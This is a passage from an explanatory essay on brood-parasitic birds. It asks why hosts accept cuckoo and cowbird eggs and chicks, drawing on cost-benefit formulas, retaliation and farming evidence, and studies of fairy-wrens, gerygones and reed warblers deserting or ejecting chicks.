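For this to be right, species that accept must meet fewer cowbirds than their own thresholds. We can check whether that is plausible by rearranging the formula for p*. Accepting pays only if:

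C > Bp / (1 − p)

Cowbirds laid in 28% of indigo bunting nests in Missouri. At that rate, accepting is the better choice only if a bunting that rejected would lose at least 39% as many young in each unparasitised nest as it saved in each parasitised one. Losses that high would be surprising, because buntings lay plain, pale eggs and cowbirds lay spotted ones. Davies also cites Rothstein's calculations that many cowbird hosts would clearly do better to reject, even after allowing for the likely losses from rejecting.

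Takasu suggested comparing the thresholds of many hosts. If he is right, the species with the lowest thresholds should be the ones that reject, whereas a shortage of mutations should produce no such pattern. Rejecters do tend to be larger birds, which may remove eggs more easily. But larger hosts also lose less to cowbirds, which should raise their thresholds, so body size alone can't show whether he is right. Takasu acknowledged that there were too few measurements of what hosts lose by rejecting eggs to do the test properly.

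### Why young great reed warblers accept

In Takasu's models, each bird either accepts or rejects parasitic eggs for life. A population could also contain both accepters and rejecters because birds change their response as they age. *Rejection of cuckoo eggs in relation to host age* (Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi, 1992) reports evidence of this in great reed warblers at Nagano, Japan.

Researchers followed 65 warbler nests that each held a real cuckoo's egg. A cuckoo had laid the egg in 51 of the nests, and the researchers had added it to the other 14. The warblers rejected 39 of the eggs. The researchers caught many of the females and looked for worn tail feathers, which birds in their first breeding season often still have. Of the 19 females with worn feathers, 13 accepted the cuckoo's egg, compared with 9 of the 30 without them.

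Acceptance also varied over the season. Warblers rejected 87% of cuckoo eggs in nests begun before 7 June, but only 30% in nests begun over the next three weeks, when most of the young females bred. They rejected every cuckoo egg in the eight latest nests, which Lotem and colleagues thought probably belonged to birds that had already laid a clutch that year.

One hypothesis is that young birds accept a parasite's egg because they are still learning what their own eggs look like. A female that learned only her first egg might later reject another of her own that looked slightly different. Learning the whole clutch avoids this mistake, but she may also learn to recognise a cuckoo's egg as her own. If few nests contain a cuckoo's egg, learning the whole clutch could still be the better rule.

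Cowbird eggs usually look quite unlike the host's, so a host may need only one egg to learn the difference. Lotem and colleagues proposed this as a reason some cowbird hosts reliably reject foreign eggs even in their first year, while many cuckoo hosts do not.

Slow spread is a poor explanation for the age difference, because young birds would have to carry different genes from the adults around them. But the difference doesn't show that a longer period of learning is the best rule available. The researchers didn't control what the young females had learned, and worn feathers are an imperfect guide to age. Ruiz-Raya and Soler also note that some hosts update their template each time they breed, so an early mistake needn't last for life.

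Learning could explain why a population that is good at rejecting parasites' eggs still accepts some, but not why experienced birds also accept them in species like the dunnock.

### Eggs that hosts cannot remove

Some hosts struggle to get a parasite's egg out of the nest. In South Africa, the Jacobin cuckoo lays a conspicuous white egg in the nests of the Cape bulbul. The egg has a thick shell and is twice the size of the bulbul's own. Kruger (2011), in *Brood parasitism selects for no defence in a cuckoo host*, concluded that bulbuls find it very hard or impossible to eject. Bulbuls could still desert the nest, so he used field observations and experiments to build a simulation that compared deserting with accepting.

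National Geographic's *Staying out of the arms race, or when evolution goes “meh”* reports that cuckoos lay in about one bulbul nest in five, and that the bulbuls' chance of raising at least one chick is 73% without a cuckoo and 19% with one. From these numbers alone, we would expect bulbuls to desert.

But a bulbul that deserts has to nest again later in the season, when predators are more likely to attack its nest and cuckoos are more likely to lay in it. Predators attack about 20% of nests in August and about 90% in December. The risk of receiving a cuckoo's egg rises from almost nothing in August to around 40% by November.

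Cuckoos often lay at the wrong time. Some lay in nests where the bulbul chicks have already hatched, and some cuckoo eggs never hatch. A bulbul that deserted on seeing a cuckoo's egg would sometimes abandon a clutch that was in little danger. In Kruger's simulation, accepting was always better than deserting.

In the threshold formula, B is negative for these bulbuls because a parasitised bird that rejects raises fewer young than one that accepts, so no parasitism rate is high enough to make rejection worthwhile. As with the dunnock, the cuckoo gains nothing by matching the host's eggs more closely, which may be why its egg has stayed white.

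Bulbuls are probably the most convincing case of equilibrium, because Kruger compared accepting with the only alternative they seem to have. But accepting is an equilibrium only for birds that cannot remove the egg. If the egg became large and thick-shelled because hosts used to eject smaller ones, the bulbuls' acceptance is the end of an arms race. Bulbuls also defend the nest before the egg is laid, by attacking cuckoos that come near it. These attacks may be why the cuckoos lay hurriedly, and perhaps why they time their laying poorly.

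Cowbird hosts with small bills may be in a similar position. Sievert Rohwer and Carol Spaw argued in 1988 that these birds struggle to remove the cowbird's thick-shelled egg, so they must either desert the nest or accept the egg. Accepting could be better if nest sites are scarce, if food runs short later in the season, or if the host can raise some of its own young alongside the cowbird.

Whether hooded warblers do better by deserting a parasitised nest depends on their chance of nesting again. If a parasitised nest produces 0.41 young and an unparasitised one 1.29, as given earlier, a replacement nest should produce about 1.07 when cowbirds use 25% of nests. Deserting would then be better if the pair had more than a 38% chance of completing another nest. This is a rough guide, since later nests may do worse and pairs that accept the egg can also try again if the nest fails early. But deserting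 could easily be better for a small host early in the season, so a small bill isn't enough on its own to explain acceptance.

Small hosts kept most of Rothstein's miniature eggs, even though they could have removed them. This seems to count against the idea, but if a species has never been able to remove real cowbird eggs, selection would never have favoured trying, so the birds might ignore a smaller egg too.

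### Long breeding seasons

In Australia, cuckoo hosts may accept a parasite's egg because they have time to make up for a lost brood. Breeding seasons of five months are not unusual there. Michael and Lesley Brooker studied the splendid fairywren, a small bird whose chicks are evicted by a bronze-cuckoo. Young wrens stay on their parents' territory until at least the following year, and each territory can support only a limited number of birds. Pairs that raise a first brood are therefore less likely to breed again that season.

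A pair that raises a cuckoo can still breed afterwards and may end the year with as many young as its neighbours. The benefit of rejecting the cuckoo's egg could then be very small over a whole season.

A smaller B raises the threshold. With the reed warbler's C of 0.4, reducing B from 1.75 to 0.3 would raise it from 19% to 57%. But if fairywrens could remove the egg without ever losing their own, C would be zero, and rejecting the egg would be worthwhile however small B was. Davies made much the same objection. A long season explains why a cuckoo does less harm, but not why the wrens raise it.

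Poor light might make rejecting an egg risky. The shining bronze-cuckoo, another Australian species, lays dark eggs in domed nests, where they are hard to see, so a host that tried to remove one could easily remove one of its own instead. Without measurements of how often this happens, the long breeding season is at best a partial explanation for why hosts accept the eggs.

### Punishment for rejecting

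Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1979 that parasites might retaliate against hosts that reject their eggs, an idea biologists call the mafia hypothesis. If a parasite returned to the nest, found its egg gone and destroyed the host's own eggs or chicks, the host could do better by accepting the parasite's egg.

Suppose an accepter raises a young alongside the parasite, and an ejecter that escapes retaliation raises e. If parasites destroy a share q of ejecters' nests, accepting is better when:

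q > 1 − a/e

A host that raises three young with a parasite and four without it should accept if retaliation follows more than a quarter of ejections. For the hooded warbler, using the earlier estimate of what rejection could save, the figure is about 57%. If the parasite's chick kills the whole brood, a is zero, and even certain retaliation gives the host no reason to accept. (This leaves out nesting again, which matters below.)

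In 1995, Manuel Soler and colleagues reported the first experimental evidence, from magpies in Spain, which can raise some of their own young alongside a great spotted cuckoo. The researchers removed cuckoo eggs from magpie nests. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*, they later found more than half of the nests completely destroyed, and smashed eggs or injured chicks in several others. Nests in the comparison group fared better.

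Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that magpies in later experiments were more likely to accept a cuckoo's egg after losing a clutch in this way. Retaliation can't bring back the egg the cuckoo has lost, so it benefits her only if the same host, or another she will use, accepts a later one.

*Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance* (Hoover and Robinson, 2007) reports a more controlled experiment on prothonotary warblers in Illinois. The warblers nested in boxes on greased poles, which kept out nearly all other predators. A 44-millimetre entrance let cowbirds in, while a 32-millimetre one admitted only the warblers. Over four years, the researchers studied 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair.

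| Could cowbirds enter? | Cowbird's egg | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Researchers removed it | 46 | 56% |
| Throughout | None laid | 72 | 20% |
| Throughout | Researchers left it | 32 | 6% |
| Only until incubation began | Researchers removed it | 16 | 0% |
| Never | None laid | 16 | 0% |

The nests that researchers closed to cowbirds are good evidence that cowbirds did the damage. After researchers removed the cowbird egg from these nests, the warblers didn't abandon or destroy any of their own clutches. Cowbirds could also reach 17 late nests after the cowbird laying season had ended, and all of these survived.

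Nests produced 60% fewer young warblers when the researchers removed the cowbird's egg than when they left it. Pairs that lost a clutch usually laid again, and cowbirds parasitised 85% of the 20 replacement nests that the researchers could follow, compared with 36% of 81 other nests from the same period. A cowbird could therefore gain by destroying a nest, provided she was one of the cowbirds that laid in the replacement.

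It is less clear that the cowbirds were retaliating. They also destroyed 20% of the nests in which they hadn't laid, which looks like farming. A farming parasite destroys a clutch too far advanced to be useful, so that the host lays again and the parasite gets another chance to lay. If a cowbird can't tell a nest that has lost her egg from one that never had a cowbird egg, farming would put both kinds of nest at risk.

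Hoover and Robinson took the difference between 56% and 20% as evidence of retaliation. But cowbirds had certainly found every nest in the group with 56% losses, and may have overlooked many of the unparasitised ones. Farming of the nests they knew about could therefore explain some of the difference. To distinguish retaliation from farming, researchers would need to follow individual female cowbirds and see whether each returns to nests that have lost her egg.

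The experiment also covered only one nesting attempt per pair, so it didn't measure how many young an ejecter would raise over a season. Hoover and Robinson thought ejecters were unlikely to catch up with accepters, because cowbirds laid in so many of the replacement nests.

### Is retaliation common?

Records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia show no sign that cowbirds retaliate when their eggs are removed. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, compared 116 nests from which researchers had removed cowbird eggs with 46 in which the eggs had stayed. The nests from which eggs had been removed were more likely to produce young juncos, and did about as well as 1,539 unparasitised nests.

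This wasn't a planned experiment, and the researchers didn't choose at random which eggs to remove. The juncos also had little to gain by accepting, since only 5 of the 46 nests with a cowbird's egg fledged any junco young. Accepting would benefit them only if retaliation were almost certain. Turner and colleagues also suggest that retaliation may not have had time to evolve there, since cowbirds reached the area only in the 1960s.

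Evidence from other places is mixed. Song sparrows hatched fewer of their own eggs when researchers removed cowbird eggs from their nests. Where conservationists have reduced cowbird numbers, nest predation has sometimes fallen but often hasn't changed. We would expect a clearer effect if cowbirds regularly destroyed nests wherever they live. Some hosts also eject cowbird eggs across much of North America, so retaliation can't be severe enough everywhere to stop them.

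### Farmers and mafia

Farmers and retaliators both destroy host nests, but they affect the value of accepting differently. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) models a population with farmers, retaliators and parasites that never destroy nests. Hosts could always accept, always reject, or reject at first and accept only after losing a nest.

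The important comparison is between a host that accepts at once and one that rejects until a parasite retaliates. The first always bears the cost of raising the chick, n. The second pays a cost r for rejecting. If the parasite is a retaliator, it must also build a new nest, at a cost s, and then raise a chick after all. If retaliators lay in a share x of parasitised nests, accepting at once is better when:

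x > (n − r) / (n + s)

For example, if a host loses two eggs by raising the chick, one by nesting again and none by rejecting, accepting is better only if more than two thirds of the parasites are retaliators.

This formula doesn't include farmers, because they destroy a nest before laying in it and so harm hosts that would accept their egg as much as hosts that would reject it. If the cowbirds in Illinois were only farming, their attacks would give the warblers no reason to accept. It therefore matters what the cowbirds were responding to.

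In the model, host and parasite strategies keep cycling. When most hosts reject at first, retaliators do well because they return and get a second egg accepted. As retaliators become common, hosts that accept at once do better. Parasites can then succeed without retaliating, so farmers replace the retaliators, and hosts again do better by rejecting at first.

At a certain mix of these types, all do equally well, but any small disturbance grows into large cycles. During part of each cycle, hosts accept because accepting is the best policy. During another part, they still accept even though retaliators have become too rare to justify it. Both explanations of acceptance could be true of one population at different times. If rejecting the egg harms a host at least as much as raising the chick does, the cycles stop and every host accepts.

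An earlier paper by the same three modellers, *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014), helps to explain why a parasite would retaliate. Retaliation does nothing for the egg she has lost, but it can benefit her later young, though only if hosts change their response after suffering a loss.

The result also depends on retaliators returning to the same host. Abou Chakra and colleagues assumed that they do, and that they destroy every new clutch until the host accepts. Another team assumed that retaliators were no more likely than other parasites to return, and found that hosts should always reject. Replacement nests in Illinois were often parasitised, which gives some support to the first assumption, but Hoover and Robinson didn't establish that the same females returned.

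The threat of retaliation is a poor explanation for why hosts of evicting parasites accept their eggs. A reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood. If it ejected the egg and the cuckoo destroyed the clutch, it could start again at once, perhaps without a cuckoo next time. Davies pointed out that such a host should do better to reject the egg or desert the nest, unless the cuckoo could follow it to every new nest.

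### Hosts that still seem to accept at a loss

The drawbacks of rejecting an egg explain well why reed warblers keep well-matched eggs and why Cape bulbuls keep eggs they can't remove. The equilibrium explanation is plausible for the prothonotary warbler, but it depends on whether cowbirds really retaliate against hosts that reject their eggs. Some other hosts that accept eggs are much harder to explain this way.

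National Geographic suggests that accepting the egg may also be the dunnock's best option. Suppose that 6% of nests are parasitised and that a dunnock could save three of its eggs by removing a cuckoo's. Accepting would be better only if a rejecter mistakenly removed at least 0.19 of its own eggs per unparasitised nest, or about one egg in every five nests. The two birds' eggs look so different that it is hard to see why a dunnock would make so many mistakes. Retaliation by the cuckoo can't be the reason either, because a dunnock that accepts the egg loses its whole brood anyway when the cuckoo chick evicts it.

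The eastern phoebe, a cowbird host, presents the same problem. It can eject eggs, and it loses so much by accepting them that retaliation could hardly leave it worse off. Hoover and Robinson themselves said that the mafia explanation does not apply to hosts that lose nearly all their young.

A host may do better to reject a parasite's egg even when rejection does some harm. Turner and colleagues note that Baltimore orioles often damage their own eggs when they remove a cowbird's. The orioles still remove it, presumably because they would lose more by keeping it.

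Dunnocks and phoebes may face some loss that nobody has measured, but that explanation is no better supported than a missing mutation. Biologists can't directly observe C, the loss a rejecter would suffer in an unparasitised nest, in a species where no bird rejects. They can estimate it from close relatives that do reject, as long as those relatives' eggs are about as easy to tell from the parasite's.

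## Why do hosts that reject strange eggs feed strange chicks?

A reed warbler that throws a badly matched egg out of its nest will feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like its own young. Neither lag nor equilibrium easily explains this. If reed warblers have had time to evolve a defence against cuckoo eggs, it is odd that they haven't had time to evolve one against cuckoo chicks. They may keep a well-matched egg because they would often throw out one of their own by mistake, but a cuckoo chick should be easier to tell apart, since it outweighs a whole reed warbler brood by the time it is eight or nine days old.

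In 1993, Arnon Lotem proposed that a host could learn to recognise its chicks the same way it learns its eggs, but that this learning would do more harm than good where the parasite's chick evicts everything else from the nest.

### Learning the wrong chick

Suppose a bird learns what its young look like from the chicks in its first nest, and abandons any that look different in later nests. It learns to recognise its own chicks as long as no cuckoo hatches in that first nest. If one does, it is soon the only chick left to learn from, so in later nests the parents feed cuckoos and abandon their own young.

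If 1,000 pairs each face a 6% chance of raising a cuckoo, then after the first nest 940 pairs have learned to recognise their own chicks and 60 have learned to recognise the cuckoo as theirs. In the next nest, 6% of the 940, or about 56 pairs, find a cuckoo chick and correctly abandon it. Of the 60 misled pairs, 94%, also about 56, hatch their own chicks and abandon them.

Correct and mistaken rejections are equally common at any parasitism rate, because each requires one nest with a cuckoo and one without, in opposite orders. So learning is worthwhile only if the host gains more from a correct rejection than it loses from a mistaken one.

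Let k be the value of a normal brood, and g the value of what a pair recovers by abandoning a cuckoo chick. If p is again the parasitism rate, and every cuckoo egg hatches, the average value of each later nest is:

- (1 − p)k for pairs that accept every chick
- (1 − p)[(1 − p)k + pg] for pairs that learn from their first brood.

The second expression counts only the pairs that learned correctly, since misled pairs raise none of their own young. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

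advantage of learning = p(1 − p)(g − k)

This is negative whenever g is less than k. A pair that abandons a cuckoo chick has already lost its eggs, so it can usually gain at most a later brood, which may fail or receive another cuckoo. If k is 4 and g is 1, a learner raises 0.17 fewer young per later nest at a parasitism rate of 6%, and 0.75 fewer at 50%. Unlike egg rejection, which becomes worthwhile once parasites are common enough, this kind of learning is not worthwhile at any parasitism rate.

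The formula assigns a value of zero to misled pairs that abandon their own chicks, although these pairs might nest again. That seems reasonable, because they would abandon the next brood too.

The same mistake does much less harm with eggs. A first clutch that contains a cuckoo's egg usually also contains several of the host's own. A bird that learns the whole clutch may later accept cuckoo eggs like the one it learned, but it won't throw out its own. Among the 1,000 pairs, there would again be about 56 chances to reject a cuckoo's egg correctly, and no misled pairs would destroy their own clutches.

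Lotem's model therefore predicts that hosts should learn to recognise chicks mainly where the parasite's chick grows up beside theirs. The rufous-bellied thrush fits this prediction, since it favours its own chicks over the shiny cowbird in the same nest. But many other hosts feed cowbirds readily, so growing up together isn't enough to make hosts discriminate.

American coots, which lay eggs in each other's nests, provide some indirect support. According to a news release from the University of California, Santa Cruz, coots use the first chicks to hatch each year as the standard for judging the rest. Cuckoo and cowbird chicks tend to hatch before the host's, so a host that followed the same rule would use the wrong chick as its standard.

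Coots show that birds can learn to recognise their own chicks when they have a reliable sign of which ones are theirs. *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* used mathematical models to compare ways of learning, but found that differences in breeding success didn't fully explain why coots learn to recognise their chicks afresh each year.

### Does recognition have to be learned?

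Tomáš Grim, a Czech biologist, has argued that Lotem's model doesn't describe most hosts. Grim (2011) points out in *Ejecting chick cheats* that the model assumes birds have to learn what their young look like, so first-time breeders can't recognise a parasite. If a bird inherits the ability to recognise its own chicks, a cuckoo in its first nest can't mislead it.

Grim's evidence is largely about eggs. In many host species, first-time breeders often reject foreign eggs, and studies have typically found no link between a female's age and her ability to recognise them. Some species reject nearly every foreign egg, so few of their inexperienced birds can be accepting them.

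Great reed warblers are an exception. Lotem and colleagues found that young females at Nagano accepted cuckoo eggs more often than older females did. Moskát, Bán and Hauber (2014), in *Naïve hosts of avian brood parasites accept foreign eggs*, later tested the same birds repeatedly with the same type of foreign egg. First-time breeders accepted the eggs, while older birds became better at telling foreign eggs from their own during laying.

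A young female may learn to recognise her own eggs during the first few days of laying and then reject a foreign one that appears later, so rejection by first-time breeders doesn't prove that recognition is innate. Even if birds do recognise their own eggs innately, they may still have to learn to recognise their chicks. Grim notes that few studies of chick rejection consider the parents' experience, and that those few give no sign of misimprinting, except in birds like coots that parasitise their own species.

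Lotem's argument seems sound for the rule he considered, but hosts could follow other rules. A bird could avoid the mistake by learning only from broods of several chicks, since a common cuckoo chick is nearly always alone in the nest. It could also have an inborn preference for chicks with its own species' mouth colour. If such rules would work and hosts haven't evolved them, feeding the cuckoo is partly a case of evolutionary lag, even though learning from the first brood would make things worse.

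### Why chicks may be rarer than eggs

In *The evolution of nestling discrimination by hosts of parasitic birds*, Grim (2006) compared the published explanations for why hosts so rarely reject chicks and judged that none worked in general. Nearly every group of birds, including those that hosts belong to, has abilities that could help it reject a foreign chick, but hosts don't use them against parasites. Grim thought the most likely reason was that too few hosts meet a parasite's chick for selection to favour rejecting it.

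A host that removes a parasite's egg never meets the chick. Suppose cuckoos lay in 6% of nests and hosts remove 80% of the cuckoo eggs. Then only 1.2% of nests, or about one in 83, reach the chick stage with a cuckoo. Grim calls this the rarer-enemy effect. It extends the rare-enemy effect to cases where the host's own defence makes the enemy rarer.

The rarer cuckoo chicks are, the less often hosts can mistakenly reject their own broods before rejection does more harm than good. Suppose that rejecting a cuckoo chick lets a host raise one more young bird on average, while wrongly rejecting a normal brood loses four. If 6% of nests contain a cuckoo chick, always rejecting it benefits hosts only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one in 63 normal broods. If only 1.2% of nests contain one, the limit is about one in 330.

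This explanation works best for hosts that remove most of the parasite's eggs, but British reed warblers reject only about one in five real cuckoo eggs. If cuckoos lay in 6% of nests, nearly 5% should still end up with a cuckoo chick, so chicks would be only slightly rarer than eggs. For these warblers, the small benefit of rejecting a chick probably matters more. A warbler that removes the egg can save the rest of its clutch, but by the time it can judge the chick, the clutch is usually gone.

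Dunnocks don't quite fit this explanation either. They accept cuckoo eggs, so they do nothing to make cuckoo chicks rarer, yet they still raise the chicks. This doesn't refute Grim, who predicted that chick rejection should evolve mostly in hosts that can't stop the parasite at the egg stage, not that all such hosts would evolve it. But something else must explain why dunnocks don't reject chicks.

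### When one defence blocks another

Mathematical models have made the same idea more precise. In *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, Britton (2009) describes a model in which hosts can reject eggs, chicks, both or neither. Either defence can be better than none, but having one may remove the benefit of adding the other, an effect Britton calls strategy-blocking.

Suppose a host that rejects chicks loses 0.2 young to mistakes in each nest without a cuckoo chick, and saves 0.5 in each nest with one. Chick rejection then benefits the host only if more than 29% of nests contain a cuckoo chick. Hosts that accept every egg reach that threshold when cuckoos parasitise 29% of nests, but hosts that remove 70% of cuckoo eggs reach it only when cuckoos parasitise about 95%.

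Britton's model adds a reason why parasitism may never become that common. The numbers of parasites depend on the numbers of hosts. As the environment becomes richer, hosts increase and can support more parasites:

1. With few hosts, there are no parasites, and hosts without a defence do best.
2. With more hosts, parasites can survive, but remain too scarce to make a defence worthwhile.
3. Once parasites are common enough, hosts that reject eggs gradually replace those that don't. Parasite numbers stay level while this happens.
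4. After the replacement, parasites can increase again, but only up to the point at which the hosts barely replace themselves.

In the model, with figures chosen for reed warblers, hosts that reject eggs never do better by rejecting chicks too, because cuckoo chicks remain too rare however rich the environment is.

With figures for the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, the order is reversed, so rejecting chicks becomes worthwhile first and prevents egg rejection from evolving. Fairy-wrens have a longer breeding season than reed warblers and their eggs hatch sooner, so a pair that deserts a cuckoo chick has a much better chance of raising another brood that year. This gives fairy-wrens a larger g in the earlier formula.

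The blocking depends on the harm that a defence does in nests without a parasite. A defence that did no harm there would be worth having even against a very rare enemy, so hosts could accumulate several. Britton also found no fundamental reason why a host shouldn't reject both eggs and chicks. Hosts might do both in a rich environment where they produce many young relative to their death rate.

### Fairy-wrens that desert the chick

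Superb fairy-wrens don't recognise the eggs of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo, whose chick evicts their brood, but they often defend themselves later by deserting the chick. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003) that the wrens deserted about 40% of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks and all the chicks of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses their nests only occasionally.

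The fairy-wrens seem to respond both to a chick being alone in the nest and to its begging calls. If they relied only on the number of chicks, they would sometimes desert their own last survivor, so the calls may help them avoid this mistake. Using both cues may also explain why Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo escapes desertion more often, if its chicks sound more like fairy-wren chicks.

In 2012, Diane Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported that fairy-wren chicks learn a vocal "password" while still in the egg, and that parents use it to tell their own chicks from cuckoos. If so, the parents don't have to learn what their chicks are like from the first one they raise, and they can avoid the mistake in Lotem's model of learning to recognise a cuckoo as their own.

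Fairy-wrens also adjust how readily they reject a chick according to the risk of parasitism, which they judge by whether adult cuckoos are nearby. Great reed warblers similarly adjust how readily they reject eggs when they have already found an obviously foreign one.

Fairy-wrens that desert a cuckoo chick avoid the weeks of care it still needs and gain time to nest again, though they can't save their own brood, which the cuckoo has already evicted. Desertion has apparently killed enough cuckoo chicks to affect their evolution. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010), a review of the observations and experiments, concludes that the cuckoo's chicks evolved to resemble fairy-wren chicks because hosts rejected those that didn't.

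### Gerygones that carry it out

In Australia, the little bronze-cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of gerygones, which are small insect-eating songbirds. In 2010, Sato and colleagues, and separately Tokue and Ueda, filmed gerygone parents picking up live cuckoo chicks in their bills and dropping them outside the nest. Biologists already knew that some hosts desert parasite chicks, peck them or feed them less, but nobody had seen a host remove a living one.

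Both teams filmed only a few nests. Grim reports that the parents Sato and colleagues watched made many mistakes, throwing out some of their own chicks. The parents Tokue and Ueda watched made none, but we can't infer much about their error rate from so few nests. Birds also remove sick and dead chicks from their nests, so researchers would need to check that the ejected cuckoos were healthy.

If gerygones act soon enough, they recover far more than a fairy-wren does. The gerygones Tokue and Ueda studied removed the cuckoo almost as soon as it hatched, before it could evict any eggs or chicks, and so kept the rest of their brood. In this case, g is nearly as large as the value of the brood.

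The ejected cuckoos had also hatched shortly after the gerygones' own chicks, so the parents had seen their own young and might have learned from them. Grim thought the time was too short for this to be likely. If they did learn, the danger in Lotem's model would be much smaller, because the cuckoo wasn't the only chick they had seen.

Gerygones may leave the little bronze-cuckoo's egg in the nest because they can't easily see it. Like the shining bronze-cuckoo, the little bronze-cuckoo lays dark eggs that are hard to see in a domed nest. Grim mentions that gerygones can eject experimental eggs that look unlike their own, and suggests that the cuckoo's eggs became dark because hosts threw out more visible ones. If so, the arms race between them did include an egg stage, which the cuckoo won by evolving dark eggs.

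Gerygones may also gain by keeping the cuckoo's egg for a while, an idea called the egg dilution effect. Suppose a nest holds two gerygone eggs and one cuckoo egg when another cuckoo arrives and removes an egg at random. The chance that she takes a gerygone egg is two in three. If the parents had already removed the cuckoo's egg, she would certainly take one of theirs. Keeping the egg until it hatches could therefore be better where clutches are small and a second cuckoo often lays in the same nest, provided the parents then remove the cuckoo chick in time.

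### Reed warblers that stop feeding

Reed warblers sometimes desert a cuckoo chick. At fishponds in the south-east Czech Republic, they deserted 9 of 57 cuckoo chicks (15.8%). Yet they will feed any chick an experimenter puts in their nest, so they don't seem to recognise the cuckoo. Grim (2006), in *Experimental evidence for chick discrimination without recognition in a brood parasite host*, tested three possible triggers for desertion: the amount of work, the presence of only one chick, and the length of time spent feeding it.

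Grim swapped warbler broods that differed in age by about five days. Parents that received younger chicks had to feed for longer than normal, while those that received older chicks finished early. Some nests held four chicks and others only one, so a pair that fed one chick for a long time did less work overall than a normal pair. This separates the effect of time from the effect of effort.

| Length of care | Chicks in the nest | Nests | Deserted |
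|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than normal | Four | 13 | 3 |
| Longer than normal | One | 14 | 3 |
| Normal | Four or one | 48 | 0 |
| Shorter than normal | Four or one | 30 | 0 |

Only pairs that had to feed for longer than normal deserted. Having a single chick wasn't enough to cause desertion, since no pair deserted one that left on time. Pairs with four chicks deserted about as often as pairs with one, which counts against exhaustion as the trigger. But six desertions are too few to rule out some effect of effort.

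The age at which warblers desert cuckoos also suggests that they respond to how long they have been caring for a chick. A cuckoo needs more food than an average warbler brood from about its eighth day, but the warblers deserted cuckoos at 14.6 days on average. In the experiment, they deserted after 12.1 days of care, compared with the normal 11.2 days of care. Cuckoos may last longer because their begging delays desertion, or because a 50-gram chick takes longer to starve than a 10-gram one.

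The sudden drop in chick size probably didn't cause the desertions. The parents kept feeding for three to six days after the swap, and an equally sudden increase in chick size caused no desertions.

Grim calls this discrimination without recognition. The parents only need to stop feeding after a certain time, perhaps because a hormone falls, and they can do this without knowing what a cuckoo looks like. In pied flycatchers, for example, prolactin, a hormone linked to parental care, stays high for 16 or 17 days after incubation begins. It then drops in females whose eggs have not hatched, even if they are still incubating.

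This rule avoids Lotem's problem, because a bird that doesn't learn what its chicks look like can't learn to recognise the wrong chick as its own. It would also be hard for cuckoos to overcome. They stay in the nest for 17 to 21 days and already seem to grow as fast as their food allows, and they are too weak to grip the reeds and leave before about 16 days. A warbler that deserts after two weeks avoids another week of feeding the cuckoo in the nest and two or three weeks of feeding it outside.

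### How often would a time limit go wrong?

*A recognition free mechanism for reliable rejection* (2007), a commentary on Grim's experiment, describes the mechanism as potentially free of drawbacks. Grim counted no mistakes in 78 nests, but the parents at 30 of them provided care for less time than normal, so they had no reason to desert. The other 48 nests are too few to tell whether mistakes are rare enough.

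Suppose again that warblers gain one young by deserting a cuckoo chick and lose four by deserting a normal brood. If 6% of nests contain a cuckoo chick and warblers desert 16% of those, the rule increases the number of young they raise only if they wrongly desert fewer than about one normal brood in 400. Even if the true rate were several times higher, a sample of 48 nests could easily show no mistakes.

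Still, mistakes should be very rare. Normal broods in the study always left the nest within 13 days, so a limit slightly above that would affect them mainly when something slowed the chicks down, such as a long spell of bad weather. The difference between a host's own eggs and a well-matched cuckoo egg is less clear.

Although the rule seems useful, 21 of the 27 pairs kept feeding their late broods. Some of these chicks, however, left early or died. Grim suggests that cuckoos have probably used this population for only a short time, which would make the low rate of desertion a case of evolutionary lag. These warblers also reject relatively few eggs.

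The time limit may also have had nothing to do with cuckoos originally. Without parasites, it would almost never affect a brood, so there would have been little selection against it. Grim argued that parasitism would then favour stricter limits, and proposed comparing populations with and without cuckoos to test this. The limit isn't universal. In an experiment published in 2013, Manuel Soler and colleagues made magpies care for their chicks for longer than usual, and the magpies didn't desert.

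### Which explanation predicted the exceptions?

All three cases involve cuckoos whose chicks evict their nestmates, where Lotem's model predicts that hosts shouldn't learn to recognise chicks.

| Host | Real cuckoo eggs | Cuckoo chicks | Mistakes with own chicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superb fairy-wren | Accepts them | Deserts many | Possible when only one chick survives |
| Gerygones | Accept them | Eject some alive | Many in one study, none in another |
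| Reed warbler (Czech Republic) | Rejects relatively few | Deserts about 16% | None in 48 normal nests |

Lotem argued that it is dangerous for hosts of evicting cuckoos to recognise chicks by remembering the only chick in their first nest. The exceptions refute a broader reading of the model, that these hosts can't evolve any defence against chicks, but they do much less damage to Lotem's claim. Reed warblers use a time limit, gerygones can see their own chicks before the cuckoo hatches, and fairy-wrens may rely on a call that their chicks have learned in the egg. None of these hosts clearly depends on remembering the only chick in its first nest, which is roughly what we would expect if Lotem was right.

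The rarer-enemy and strategy-blocking arguments better predicted which hosts would reject chicks. Both imply that chick rejecters should mostly be hosts that accept the parasite's eggs, as fairy-wrens and gerygones do. *Equal rights for chick brood parasites* (Grim 2007) attributes the same prediction to a model that Planqué and colleagues published in 2002, a year before chick rejection was reported in fairy-wrens. Grim's paper came after that report but four years before the discovery in gerygones, so gerygones are a fair test of the prediction.

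Langmore and colleagues similarly argued that cuckoos start a new stage of the arms race when they get past a host's defences against eggs. On this view, chick rejection should be most common where cuckoos have got past those defences.

The Czech reed warblers fit this explanation less well, because they reject some eggs and some chicks. Britton wrote that nobody had observed a host doing both, but these warblers seem to come close. They don't contradict the model, in which a nearly harmless defence can spread even against a rare enemy. But they suggest that the harm done by mistakes can matter as much as the number of strange chicks a host meets.

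Two groups of Australian hosts are also a small sample for a general rule. If biologists had looked mainly at egg accepters, they would have found most chick rejection there even if egg rejecters did it just as often. A proper test of the prediction would examine both kinds of host with the same care.

### Has anyone looked hard enough?

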